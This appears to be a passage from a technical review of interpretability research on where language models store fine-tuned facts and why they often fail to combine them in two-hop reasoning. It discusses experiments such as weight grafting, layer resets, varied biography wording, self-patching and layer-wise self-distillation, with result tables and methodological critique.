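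All three models learned the training sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned them on "dax" facts about 20 new people and tested the matching "wug" implications. The model that had seen the implications first did much worse than the other two. It still did somewhat better than before it learned the new facts, so there must be another way to acquire the connection, but Feng and colleagues couldn't identify it.

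Next they tried to move the connection from one model to another. They took the model that had learned the facts first and calculated how its weights changed while it learned the implications. They then added this change to a second model, which had learned different facts about the same 80 people:

W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F)

W_F is the model after it learns the original facts, W_F,Impl is that model after it also learns their implications, and W_F′ is the model trained on different facts. The combined model adds the change from W_F to W_F,Impl to W_F′. For example, W_F learned that John Doe dax Tokyo, which goes with the tiger, and W_F′ learned that he dax Paris, which goes with the zebra. The combined model should answer "zebra" if the change contains a general connection from cities to animals, and "tiger" if it contains only memorized sentences.

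As a control, the researchers also added the change from a model that had learned the implications without ever seeing the facts.

| Model | Implications of its own facts | Original implications | Its own facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different facts only | 9.13 | 8.55 | 0.00 |
| With the change added | 1.13 | 3.30 | 0.10 |
| Control | 8.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

Adding the change improved the mean rank of the right animals from 9.13 to 1.13. The control stayed near chance, at 8.38, and reproduced the memorized animals instead. Most of the transferred change seems to have been general, but it wasn't purely a connection, since the original implications also became more probable (3.30).

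A stored fact and the mechanism that reads it can therefore be separate parts of a weight delta, but they may still be hard to separate by location. The components whose changes helped most while the model learned the implications overlapped only weakly with those that later processed new facts. A component's importance in the first role explained 10% of the variation in its importance in the second for feed-forward layers, and 7% for attention heads.

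These experiments imitate pretraining with a short extra training run on artificial sentences, so they show that the process can happen but not how much it contributed during OLMo's actual pretraining. If it contributed a lot, we would expect fine-tuned facts to end up where pretrained facts are, because the model's existing mechanisms can retrieve them there.

Lookup can also fail when the model has stored the fact. When Jang and colleagues asked Pythia-1.4B for the capitals of invented countries in list form, it gave the right capital only 4% of the time. An unrelated prompt can supply the signal that starts the lookup. Accuracy rose to about 99% when the researchers replaced the vector at the final token, in any one of the first seven layers, with the vector from "The weather today is". A random vector of the same length gave 0%.

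### How much depends on the learning rate

The model's ability to draw conclusions from a new fact was sensitive to the learning rate. Feng and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for their main results. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, the model seemed to learn the facts just as well but did much worse on their implications. The experiments on data order and weight transfer were also sensitive to the learning rate, as well as to the number of passes through the data.

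They repeated the work with Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, using five random seeds for each setting. The general pattern was the same but weaker, and each model needed its own learning rate. At some learning rates, all three could use a new fact as the first step, but they did worse when it was the second step. In the transfer experiment, the added change carried over more of the original animals than it had in OLMo, so these models seem to have relied more on memorizing.

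When a study finds no useful copy of a fact in some group of layers, its training settings may therefore be the reason. The OLMo results come from the settings where two-step answers worked most reliably, so they are probably closer to the best case than to what a developer would get by default.

### Training only one layer

If a fine-tuned fact needs only one location, training a single well-chosen layer should work about as well as training all of them. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) tests this. The paper is mainly about a training objective that gives more weight to the words that state a fact and less to the surrounding text. For comparison, it also reports training only W₂, the second feed-forward matrix, in one layer of a 32-layer model, as some model editing methods do.

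They tried layers 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 and 24 at three learning rates, using questions about housing law in different US states. Layer 8, a quarter of the way up, worked best. They then trained that layer on three sets of legal facts, with three random seeds for each. The resulting models beat the untrained model on all three sets but did worse than ordinary fine-tuning every time.

The gap between the untrained model and the ordinarily fine-tuned one varies by question set. On the housing questions, the score is the chance that the model ranks a state where the answer is yes above one where it is no. The untrained model scored 0.560 and the fine-tuned one 0.652. Another set used real statutes with altered values, such as a notice period of thirty-seven days. The untrained model preferred the altered value on 13% of these items, and the fine-tuned one on about 90%.

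This seems to conflict with Meng and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning a single layer of GPT-2 XL produced the intended answer 99.6% of the time. But they changed one fact at a time and then restored the model, while Heimann and Jacob trained on hundreds of facts together. One layer may be able to store any single fact but not store many reliably. Updating a single matrix also trains far fewer parameters than updating layers throughout the network, so the shortfall could reflect limited capacity rather than a need for copies at several depths. Training one matrix in each of several layers, with the same total number of parameters, would help separate the two explanations.

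### Whether fine-tuned facts have fewer copies

It seems plausible that pretrained facts have more copies than fine-tuned ones, because they usually appear in more varied wording in the training data, and each kind of sentence could strengthen a different route to the answer.

Nobody seems to have counted the copies of both kinds of fact with the same method in the same model. For pretrained facts, Hochman and colleagues found a second path in at least 80% of cases in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They consider this a lower bound because their search could miss many other combinations of layers. For fine-tuned facts, the best evidence comes from resetting groups of layers in OLMo, where two groups could each support direct recall of the new mayors almost alone. The first method finds paths through activations at the subject, and the second finds weight changes that are sufficient for recall,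 so we can't use the two results to determine which kind of fact has more copies.

The OLMo results do count against the stronger claim that a fine-tuned fact has only one copy. The model had seen each mayor just eight times, always in the same wording, and the fact was already available from both groups, so redundancy evidently doesn't require training on trillions of words.

A direct comparison looks feasible. The path search needs only a finished model, so researchers could fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on new facts and run the same search on these and on pretrained ones. They would have to match the facts by how confident the model is. An answer that leads by a wide margin can survive the loss of several components that would overturn a narrow lead. A test that checks only whether the answer survives would therefore find more paths for the fact the model is more confident about, even if the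 model stored both in the same number of places. Researchers would also need to vary how often and in how many wordings the model saw each new fact, to separate the effect of when it learned the fact from those of repetition and variety.

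## Word association as a shortcut, and how the training text decides what is learned

How a fact is worded in training can matter as much as how often the model sees it. Suppose a model trains on the sentence "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", about an invented country. To predict the last word, it could learn that Copperton is Andoria's capital, or only that "Copperton" tends to follow "Andoria" and "capital". Either would reduce the training error, and the second is probably easier to learn. According to the shortcut hypothesis, fine-tuning often teaches the model that two names occur together without teaching it the relation between them. The model would then complete the sentence correctly but fail on questions that depend on the relation.

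### Shortcuts in fine-tuned abilities

In a related study of abilities, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small transformers to count letters in a string, in some cases almost always the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a as before and adding one.

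Models that had rarely counted b in pretraining seem to have relied on the pattern, since they did well on strings that had it and poorly on strings that didn't. If the learning rate was low, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a and damaged the new ability. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper, meaning a small, localized change on top of an ability that remains mostly intact.

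They also took models that write simple stories and fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. One of these models still put a twist in 12% of its stories, and this rose to 56% after 30 steps of training to write twists again. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31%. Fine-tuning had evidently hidden much of the ability without deleting it. Facts may be different, but fine-tuning on them could also make only the smallest change needed to fit the training sentences.

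### Two ways to write the same fact

Zhang, Li and Wu tested the shortcut hypothesis by writing the same facts in two forms. The facts are the invented capitals and the animals they are famous for, 20 of each. The first form is plain statements, such as "Copperton is the capital of Andoria," with ten templates per fact.

The second form conveys the fact only indirectly. One template lists four cities with a colour each, for example green for Copperton, and then adds that the capital of Andoria is green. The other two templates are multiple-choice questions followed by the letter of the right answer. The colours, letters and other cities are random, so the model can't predict "green" from the country's name alone and has to connect Andoria with Copperton first.

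To tell word association from knowledge of the relation, the researchers calculated two ratios:

comparison ratio = P("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is") / P("Northbridge" after the same words)

negation ratio = P("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is") / P("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not")

Suppose a model gives "Copperton" a probability of 80% after "The capital of Andoria is" and gives 0.5% to "Northbridge", another invented capital. The comparison ratio is 160, so the model ranks the right city far above the wrong one. If it gives "Copperton" 76% after "The capital of Andoria is not", the negation ratio is about 1.05. The model then predicts "Copperton" whenever "Andoria" and "capital" appear, regardless of what the sentence means. If it gave "Copperton" 4% after "is not", the negation ratio would be 20.

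Models trained on the plain statements had high comparison ratios but negation ratios close to 1. Those trained on the indirect text did well on both. The table shows the percentage of each kind of question that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly after this training.

| Test | Plain statements | Indirect text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reverse question (from animal to city) | 52.5 | 97.5 |
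| Comparing the animals of two cities | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two-hop question (from country to animal) | 38.8 | 92.5 |

The gap on the harder questions remained with a larger model. LLaMA 3 70B scored 35.0% on two-hop questions after training on the plain statements and 91.2% after training on the indirect text.

The indirect text may have helped for another reason, though. To predict "green", the model has to identify the capital and then look up its colour, which is already a question in two steps. So the text may have taught the model to use new facts in a chain, as well as storing them in a better form. (Zhang, Li and Wu themselves warn that the multiple-choice score is meaningless if a model trained on the multiple-choice template.)

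The indirect text doesn't completely remove co-occurrence either. The right capital appears in every passage about its country, while any other city appears in about one in six. Whether the model can predict one name directly from the other may therefore matter more than how often the two occur together.

The learning rate could also have put the plain statements at a disadvantage. Zhang, Li and Wu tried no rate below 1 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, and in Feng and colleagues' experiments that rate was too high for OLMo-7B to draw conclusions well. The best rate differs between models, so this is only a possibility.

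### Where the association and the fact are stored

The researchers then reset the layers from both ends to locate what each model had learned. After training on plain statements, the score on simple questions depended mainly on weight changes in the middle layers. These changes had no effect on the multiple-choice score, which depended on the lowest third of the model (about the first 10 of 32 layers). After training on the indirect text, both scores depended on the lowest third.

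Training on plain statements therefore seems to have produced both a strong word association in the middle layers and a weak but usable fact in the lowest third. Hochman and colleagues found that pretrained facts also become available at the subject in the lowest third of Llama 3.1 8B. A fine-tuned fact that the model can use flexibly may thus be stored near where the model retrieves pretrained facts.

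This fits less well with Feng and colleagues' finding that copies of a new fact in the later layers are necessary when the fact is the second step of an answer. The animal is the second step in the two-hop questions about Andoria, but performance on all the reasoning tasks still depended on the lowest third of the layers. The two studies used different models, texts and learning rates, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

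### Resetting the upper layers and training again

Zhang, Li and Wu suspected that the word association prevents the model from learning the fact properly. Once the model predicts "Copperton" almost perfectly, it has little error left to learn from. So they trained LLaMA 3 8B on the plain statements, reset everything above layer 10, and trained it on the same text again. They call this active forgetting. The error rose sharply after the reset, which gave the lower layers more to learn from.

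Two-hop accuracy rose from 38.8% to 51.2%, still far below the 92.5% for the indirect text. On real facts recently added to Wikipedia, the method raised multi-hop accuracy from 61.3% to 66.2%, while rewriting the facts indirectly raised it to 74.6%. But the pretrained model already answered 81.3% of the single-fact questions in this set correctly, which means many of the facts weren't new to it.

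Training only the lowest third of the layers from the start didn't help much, and two-hop accuracy was 40.5%. The researchers think the word association then forms in those layers. If so, the lowest third can hold either kind of knowledge, and putting a fact there doesn't by itself make it usable.

All the reset experiments on the invented countries used just 40 facts and two styles of text. Later studies with thousands of facts support the broader claim that the form of the text matters, but they didn't repeat the layer-by-layer resets. The division between the lowest third and the middle layers therefore still needs confirmation.

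### Varied wording in pretraining

A model trained from scratch can also learn facts in a form it can't use. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 12-layer models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, on birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work, always in that order. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

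When each person had only one biography, the model memorized the text almost perfectly after 540 passes through the biographies, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When each person had five differently worded biographies, with the sentences in random order, it answered 96.6% correctly.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the model's last layer at the words just before each of the six details. With a single biography, a probe identified the employer nearly 100% of the time at the word directly before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time at earlier words. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person's name.

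Those sentences were enough to identify almost anyone among the 100,000 people, because 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities make more than 13 million combinations. But a question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" includes only the name. When the sentences come in random order, the name is the only identifier that is always available. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, probes could read all six details almost perfectly before the first of them appeared in the text.

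A second set of probes used only the name as input, and their accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy on questions. All these probes read the last layer, so they can't show which layers store a fact.

The birth date was the exception. The model answered 33% of questions about it even with a single biography, probably because the date always came right after the name.

Varied text about some people also improved accuracy for others. When Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people, whom they call celebrities, accuracy for the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. General text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect, so the model seems to need similar examples to learn to link biographical details to names.

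These models learned the biographies in pretraining, so late learning can't explain the failure. Facts from ordinary pretraining may avoid it mainly because the web repeats them in so many forms. If so, equally varied training data would remove some of the differences between pretrained and fine-tuned facts.

*Facts in Stats* finds a similar failure in a 4-layer transformer trained on 100 abstract facts. When the training contexts varied too little, the model could recall a fact only in contexts where it had already seen that fact. The researchers then took two tables from a model trained on varied contexts, the one that turns tokens into vectors and the one that turns the final vector into scores. With both in place, the remaining layers learned to recall facts in new contexts even from the less varied data. Replacing only one table wasn't enough. So, at least in a very small model, poor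 recall can come from the input and output tables rather than the layers between them.

Instead of rewriting documents, *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts some of the input during training, which presumably makes it harder for the model to rely on the exact preceding words. On documents about companies, this method scored 26.84 with the original text alone, compared with 22.35 for ordinary training on nine times as much rephrased text.

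### Mixing facts with questions

In the biography experiments, the model's training included no questions until it had memorized all the facts. Mixing questions about half of the people into the pretraining text raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with one biography per person.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, repeated this comparison with models that had already had ordinary pretraining. One was Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. They fine-tuned it on one biography for each of 10,000 invented people and on questions about 5,000 of them. In two-stage training, the model saw the biographies before the questions, while in mixed training it saw both in random order. A shorter version of the study, presented at a Japanese conference in March 2026, gives the percentage accuracy on questions about the other 5,000 people.

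| Detail, in the order of the biography | Two-stage training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9 | 89.0 |
| Birth city | 47.8 | 89.4 |
| University | 21.7 | 79.4 |
| Job | 19.1 | 74.5 |
| Employer | 16.4 | 64.8 |
| Blood type | 31.3 | 51.3 |
| Average | 35.9 | 74.7 |

Both models could complete about 97% of the details in the biographies themselves, so the two-stage model had stored the facts but often couldn't retrieve them. Its accuracy also fell sharply with distance from the name, as we would expect if it relied on the preceding sentences. (Blood type has only eight possible values, so it is easier to guess.)

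The two-stage average of 35.9% is well above the 9.7% that Allen-Zhu and Li found with models trained from scratch. Llama's ordinary pretraining text, which includes many people with varied biographies, may have helped the model link details to names, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. The two experiments also differ in model size and number of people, which could explain some of the gap.

The researchers compared the vectors for a biography and for the matching question at layer 26, just before the feed-forward step. The vectors for a person's job were similar enough for reliable recall in 76% of people after mixed training, but in only 20% after two-stage training. The mismatch appeared when the rest of the biography came before the statement about the job. On its own, a short statement such as "Meghan Charles was involved in work as" produced vectors much like those for the question,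 so the change from statement to question wasn't the main cause.

The researchers also looked for weights that both the biographies and the questions had changed strongly. After mixed training, these were about 9% of the roughly 5 million weights most relevant to recall, but they contributed 58.2% of the accuracy. After two-stage training, the corresponding weights contributed 27.6%. Mixed training therefore seems to make storing and retrieving a fact rely more on the same weights. However, the researchers identified these weights using data about only 20 people and didn't sort them by layer. The mixed model also trained for longer (10,571 steps, compared with 7,220), although the two-stage model had already memorized the biographies.

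A model can memorize facts first and still learn to use them later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a model memorized 100 facts for each of five relations, with a special token in place of ordinary wording. It then trained on half of these facts with ten varied prompts, which helped it recall facts from prompts it hadn't seen. The facts may have remained accessible because the memorized texts had no long run of earlier sentences for recall to depend on.

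### Practice that comes before the facts

The same sentences can also affect two models differently, depending on their earlier training. Jang and colleagues first trained one copy of Pythia-410M on 1,000 invented capitals in five forms, including questions and commands, and another copy on the same capitals only as statements. They then trained both copies on identical statements about 1,000 new capitals. When they tested the new capitals in a list form that was not in either copy's training, "- Capital of X:", the first copy got 97.7% right and the second got 0.0%.

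The practice stage helped even when its facts were false. Practice with the wrong capitals raised average accuracy on two unfamiliar forms from 1.2% to 68.1%, and practice with currencies raised it to 94.4%. But four times as much training on the new statements left the second copy at 0.0% accuracy in list form.

Without the practice, recall depended heavily on the last few words before the answer. Across sixteen forms of request, accuracy rose from 2% when only the final word matched the training sentence to 97% when the last four words did. This looks much like the shortcut hypothesis, since the model had linked each capital to the combination of its country and a particular string of words.

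Jang and colleagues also changed how the model stored facts without changing the text. While the model trained on the statements, they shifted its internal vector just before each answer towards the vector produced by a different form of request. They then tested the model without the shift. Accuracy with "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training. So the text seems to shape storage through the internal state it produces while the model learns, and that state also depends on earlier training.

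### Pretrained facts that a model can recite but not build on

Pretrained facts also vary in how usable they are. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, built new facts from 70 relations that models had learned in pretraining. For example, they replaced each place's continent with an animal chosen at random for that continent, so that all European places became "crab". They fine-tuned a model on some of the places, without mentioning continents, and tested it on the rest. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can work out the answer for Munich only by using what it already knows about the two cities.

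Before fine-tuning, they also measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the vector at the last subject token. The probe's success strongly predicted how well the new facts generalized in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across relations. It predicted generalization better than whether the model could recall the original answer. This extends Allen-Zhu and Li's finding about names to real models and facts, although a correlation can't show that readability causes generalization.

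How often the subjects appear in pretraining text doesn't explain the result. When Mehri and Schütze controlled for frequency, recall and the size of the relation, the correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82. The variety of the text might explain more than its quantity, but they didn't measure variety.

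## Why a memorized fact may not reach the layers that reason

Fine-tuning can teach a model two facts that it repeats perfectly but can't combine without writing out an intermediate step. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two other models on invented facts about couples and birthplaces, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. The models learned both facts and could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they first wrote that Russ's spouse is Hay. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training data included such questions and answers for 450 other couples. Other researchers still use the name from the paper's earlier title, *The Two-Hop Curse*.

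The models did better when one of the two facts came from pretraining. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, and was then asked who created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, though it recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the pretrained ones.

The model may store the two facts in the wrong order of layers, but that doesn't seem to fully explain why it can't combine them. If order were the only problem and facts landed at random depths, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the marriages into layers 0–12 of 32 and the birthplaces into layers 12–24, and the model still couldn't combine them. This training also weakened its recall of the single facts, which may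 explain part of the failure.

### The gap between memorizing and using

Dai and colleagues studied the problem with real facts from two public collections, one biomedical and one academic. In a chaining question, the model has to link one fact to the next, such as from embryos to a protein they express (IGFBP3) to the drug that targets it (mecasermin). In an intersection question, the model has to find what two facts have in common. For example, it learns which protein carries the drug acitretin and which carries propiolactone, along with distracting facts such as a side effect of acitretin, and then has to name the protein that carries both.

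To measure how quickly models memorized facts and learned to chain them, the researchers gave each question its own training run of 30 epochs (passes through the data), using only the facts behind that question. With LoRA, four models memorized the facts after 10 or 11 epochs on average. By the end, they answered only 30–33% of the chaining questions correctly, and the ones they learned to answer took 15 to 17 epochs. With full fine-tuning, the models memorized the facts in two or three epochs. The two Qwen models then reached about 60% on chaining, but the two Llama models stayed near 30%.

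The average delay leaves out slow cases. An answer counted as learned only after the model had given it correctly for ten epochs in a row, so the average excludes a model that first answered correctly at epoch 25 of 30.

These small runs may also make chaining look easier than it is. A model trained on only two questions, one of which begins "Which drug targets", may answer "mecasermin" to anything that begins the same way. Such guesses are less likely to succeed in runs with 1,000 facts, where the models still memorized at least 97% of the facts but answered only 8–18% of the biomedical chaining questions and 5–8% of the academic ones. The large runs also used a higher learning rate and stricter scoring. Qwen2.5-3B's chaining accuracy stayed low whether it learned 100 facts or 10,000.

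Intersection accuracy was much higher, at 77% or more in the large runs. But these questions need less reasoning, because the right protein is already the answer to both training questions.

### Copying a vector from one layer to another

Dai and colleagues suspected that the model has the fact, but not in the layers that would use it for reasoning. They tested this with self-patching, a form of activation patching that moves a vector between layers of the same model.

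The researchers first run the chaining question through the fine-tuned model and save the vectors at the subject, "embryo", after every layer. They then run the question again and overwrite the vectors at "embryo" at one layer with those saved at another. For example, they replace the vectors at layer 14 with those from layer 21, let the remaining layers run as usual and check the answer. They repeat this for every pair of layers. Nothing new enters the model, so if the answer becomes right, the vectors at "embryo" must have contained something useful that the normal run did not use.

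The results form a square map. This one has invented results for a model with only four layers.

| Copied from | Into layer 1 | Into layer 2 | Into layer 3 | Into layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Layer 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Layer 3 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Layer 4 | wrong | right | right | wrong |

On the diagonal, each vector replaces itself, so these cells show the normal model's answer, which is wrong here. Below the diagonal, a vector from a later layer goes into an earlier one and passes through some layers a second time. Above the diagonal, a vector from an earlier layer goes into a later one and skips the layers in between.

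Dai and colleagues drew such maps throughout training. Patching rarely helped before the model had memorized the facts, but afterward "right" cells appeared away from the diagonal. The model eventually answered without patching in 26 Llama runs and 43 Qwen runs. At the moment of memorization, patching some pair of layers already fully restored the answer in 73% of these Llama runs and 63% of these Qwen runs, while the unpatched models answered correctly in only 12% and 5%. With further training, the area of "right" cells grew until it reached the diagonal. In failed runs it stopped growing before then, probably because almost no training error was left.

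The table shows chaining accuracy in the large runs, first without patching and then with the best pair of layers for each question.

| Model | Biomedical, unpatched | Biomedical, best pair | Academic, unpatched | Academic, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 44.0% | 4.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4% | 54.2% | 5.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 50.4% | 6.8% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.2% | 31.6% | 8.2% | 18.2% |
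| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.6% | 40.4% | 6.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 45.8% | 7.2% | 22.2% |

Copying helped most when it went from an early or late cluster of layers into the middle layers. Copying into the last layers never helped, because by then the model has already copied the relevant information from the subject to the final token.

The late cluster fits the idea that the model finds the intermediate answer too late, but the early cluster doesn't, because copying an early vector into a middle layer skips the layers in between. Dai and colleagues conclude that the information is available both early and late but isn't aligned with what the middle layers do. The skipped layers may also do harm, for example by pushing the vector towards the memorized answer, "IGFBP3".

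### How much the best pair of layers can show

The patched results count a question as rescued if any pair of layers gives the right answer. Dai and colleagues call this an oracle, because choosing the pair requires knowing the answer. With hundreds of attempts per question, some answers could be right by luck. As a control, they inserted the vectors of a subject from an unrelated question. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 7.8% to only 15.0%, compared with 44.0% for the subject's own vectors.

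But the control used far fewer attempts. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers put the unrelated vectors only into the layer they came from. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, so the control's score reflects the best of 28 attempts per question, while self-patching's reflects the best of 756, one for each pair of different layers. The control corrected about 8% of the questions that the model had got wrong. If all attempts had the same independent chance of success, 27 times as many would correct 89% of those questions, which is more than the 39% that self-patching corrected. This calculation greatly exaggerates the role of luck, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors and the attempts are far from independent. Still, the control's 15.0% isn't a fair baseline for self-patching's 44.0%. A fair control would copy the unrelated vectors between all pairs of layers.

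Other checks also suggest the effect is real. In about 500 small runs where Qwen2.5-7B memorized the facts but never chained them, patching at the subject scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.14 at a random token. The researchers also took the vectors at "embryo" from the training question about which protein embryos express and inserted them into the chaining question. In Qwen2.5-3B, the same pairs of layers tended to work (the correlation was 0.80). The training question doesn't mention drugs, so the useful vector must form without information about the second step.

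Depth probably doesn't explain all of the failures. If it did, the model should succeed when it can write down the intermediate answer, but asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason in two written steps raised its accuracy on biomedical chaining only from 12.4% to 39.0%. Training on short answers may have made the model worse at writing out its reasoning, and the scoring counted any output without the label "Answer:" as wrong, but these problems probably don't account for all of the remaining failures.

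### Training the middle layers to resemble later ones

Dai and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD). It adds a term to the usual loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ · average over subject tokens of ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_mid is the subject's vector halfway up the model and h_late is its vector three quarters of the way up, for example at layers 14 and 21 of 28. The extra term is small when the two vectors are similar, and λ sets its weight. Training treats h_late as fixed, so the term changes only the layers up to the middle. The model trains only on single facts, with no patching afterwards.

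The next table gives biomedical chaining accuracy, averaged over the last 20 of 50 epochs and three random seeds.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 11.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 9.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 14.8% | 15.7% |

Accuracy on chaining questions nearly doubled in the Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in the Llama models, and all four models still recalled at least 97% of the single facts. This is stronger evidence than the oracle results because every question uses the same pair of layers. But the gain is much smaller than in the oracle results, and the models still get more than four in five chaining questions wrong.

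It isn't clear that the method works by moving a fact from late layers to the middle. In pilot runs with the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave 15.3% and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 15.9%, so the direction hardly mattered for this pair. Applying the same term to the tokens just before the subject gave 10.1%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the token position did matter.

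The method did badly in an outside test. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, changed facts such as a person's citizenship and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. After LRSD, the three models answered 11–25% of such questions correctly, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B also got only 7% of the unrelated facts it had known right after LRSD, compared with 65% after ordinary fine-tuning. Shi wrote one fact at a time, and each contradicted something the model already knew, so the method may need different settings there. But Dai and colleagues don't report how LRSD affects unrelated facts.

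### Whether pretrained facts have the same problem

Models also often fail to combine facts from pretraining. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-J on two-hop questions about real entities. When a model could recall both single facts, Llama 3 8B answered 59% of the questions correctly and GPT-J answered 44%.

*Hopping Too Late* looked for the cause by comparing successes with failures in six models. It copied the vector at "Imagine" from each layer into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the vector represents, and recorded the first layer whose vector led the model to describe the bridge entity, John Lennon. In Llama 3 8B (32 layers), the bridge entity became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered the two-hop question correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it didn't. The delay was smaller in three of the other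 models. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures, so lateness can explain only some of the failures.

Back-patching copies vectors from later layers into earlier ones. It rescued between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token. Self-patching extends this by copying in both directions. Back-patching has the same weakness as the oracle, though, because a question counts as rescued if any pair of layers works. The similar results still suggest that pretrained and fine-tuned facts can fail to reach the reasoning layers in similar ways.

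*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) shows how deep into a model a bridge entity learned in pretraining, such as the state that links a city to a capital, stays useful. Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, correctly completed 25 of 46 prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Most of its errors gave the state, such as Florida, instead of the capital. When it answered correctly, the state was readable at the city's name from about layer 7. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" in layer 21 usually made the model answer Sacramento, and such swaps worked for 92% of pairs.

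From layer 25 on, changing the vector at the city's name had no effect, because the information needed for the answer had already reached the final token. A bridge entity that becomes available at "Dallas" only after that point would come too late to affect the answer. "Texas" was also readable at the final token from layer 23, but swapping it there gave the new capital in at most 8% of cases, so the model evidently doesn't use every copy that a researcher can read.

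A strict order of steps describes longer chains less well. In Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues could read the final answer to four-hop questions at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than they could read the first bridge entity at the subject (layer 5.6). They found no such reversal in two-hop questions. They suggest that early layers recall many possible answers at once and later attention selects among them.

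Shi compared both kinds of fact on the same chains. Three models combined their pretrained facts correctly in 51–54% of cases, but in 30% after ordinary fine-tuning had replaced the first fact with a new one. So pretrained facts have the same problem, but less often. Part of the difference may come from conflict with the old fact rather than from learning the new one late. In layer 24 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, the vector that should represent the new country was still closer to the old country in 62% of cases.

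The failure may not require late learning. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) links it to what the model saw in pretraining. For a held-out group of people, models that got each of two facts right on its own still rarely answered questions that combined them, such as when a person's friend was born. Mehri and Schütze call pretrained facts "inert" when a model can recall them but not build on them in a given task.

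### The right place but the wrong form

A fact may be stored in a suitable layer but in a form that the next step of reasoning can't use. When a model trains on "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find where Russ's spouse was born, it needs Hay as the input to a second lookup. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents Hay differently as an output than as an input.

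Shi's experiments support this. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model that Lena Hart, an invented person, is a citizen of Japan. Shi ran the sentence "This is about Japan" through the original model and saved the vector at "Japan". Shi then inserted it into a middle layer of the fine-tuned model, replacing the vector at the end of "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions from 21–28%, depending on how the model had learned the fact, to 54–55%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This control is fairer than the one for self-patching because it changed the same layer and token. The model can evidently still get from a country to its head of state, but the fine-tuned fact doesn't supply the country in a form it can use.

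Shi then added a training term much like the one in LRSD, except that it pulls the phrase about Lena Hart's country towards the vector for "Japan" in the neutral sentence, where LRSD uses the model's own later layers as the target. With this term, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 54% for its pretrained facts. So it seems to matter what the vector represents, as well as how early it appears.

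*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how training could produce such a mismatch. The researchers trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on symbolic facts. Some facts also appeared as steps in two-hop training questions, while others appeared only on their own. The model eventually learned to use a fact it had seen only on its own as the first step of a new two-hop question, but never as the second step.

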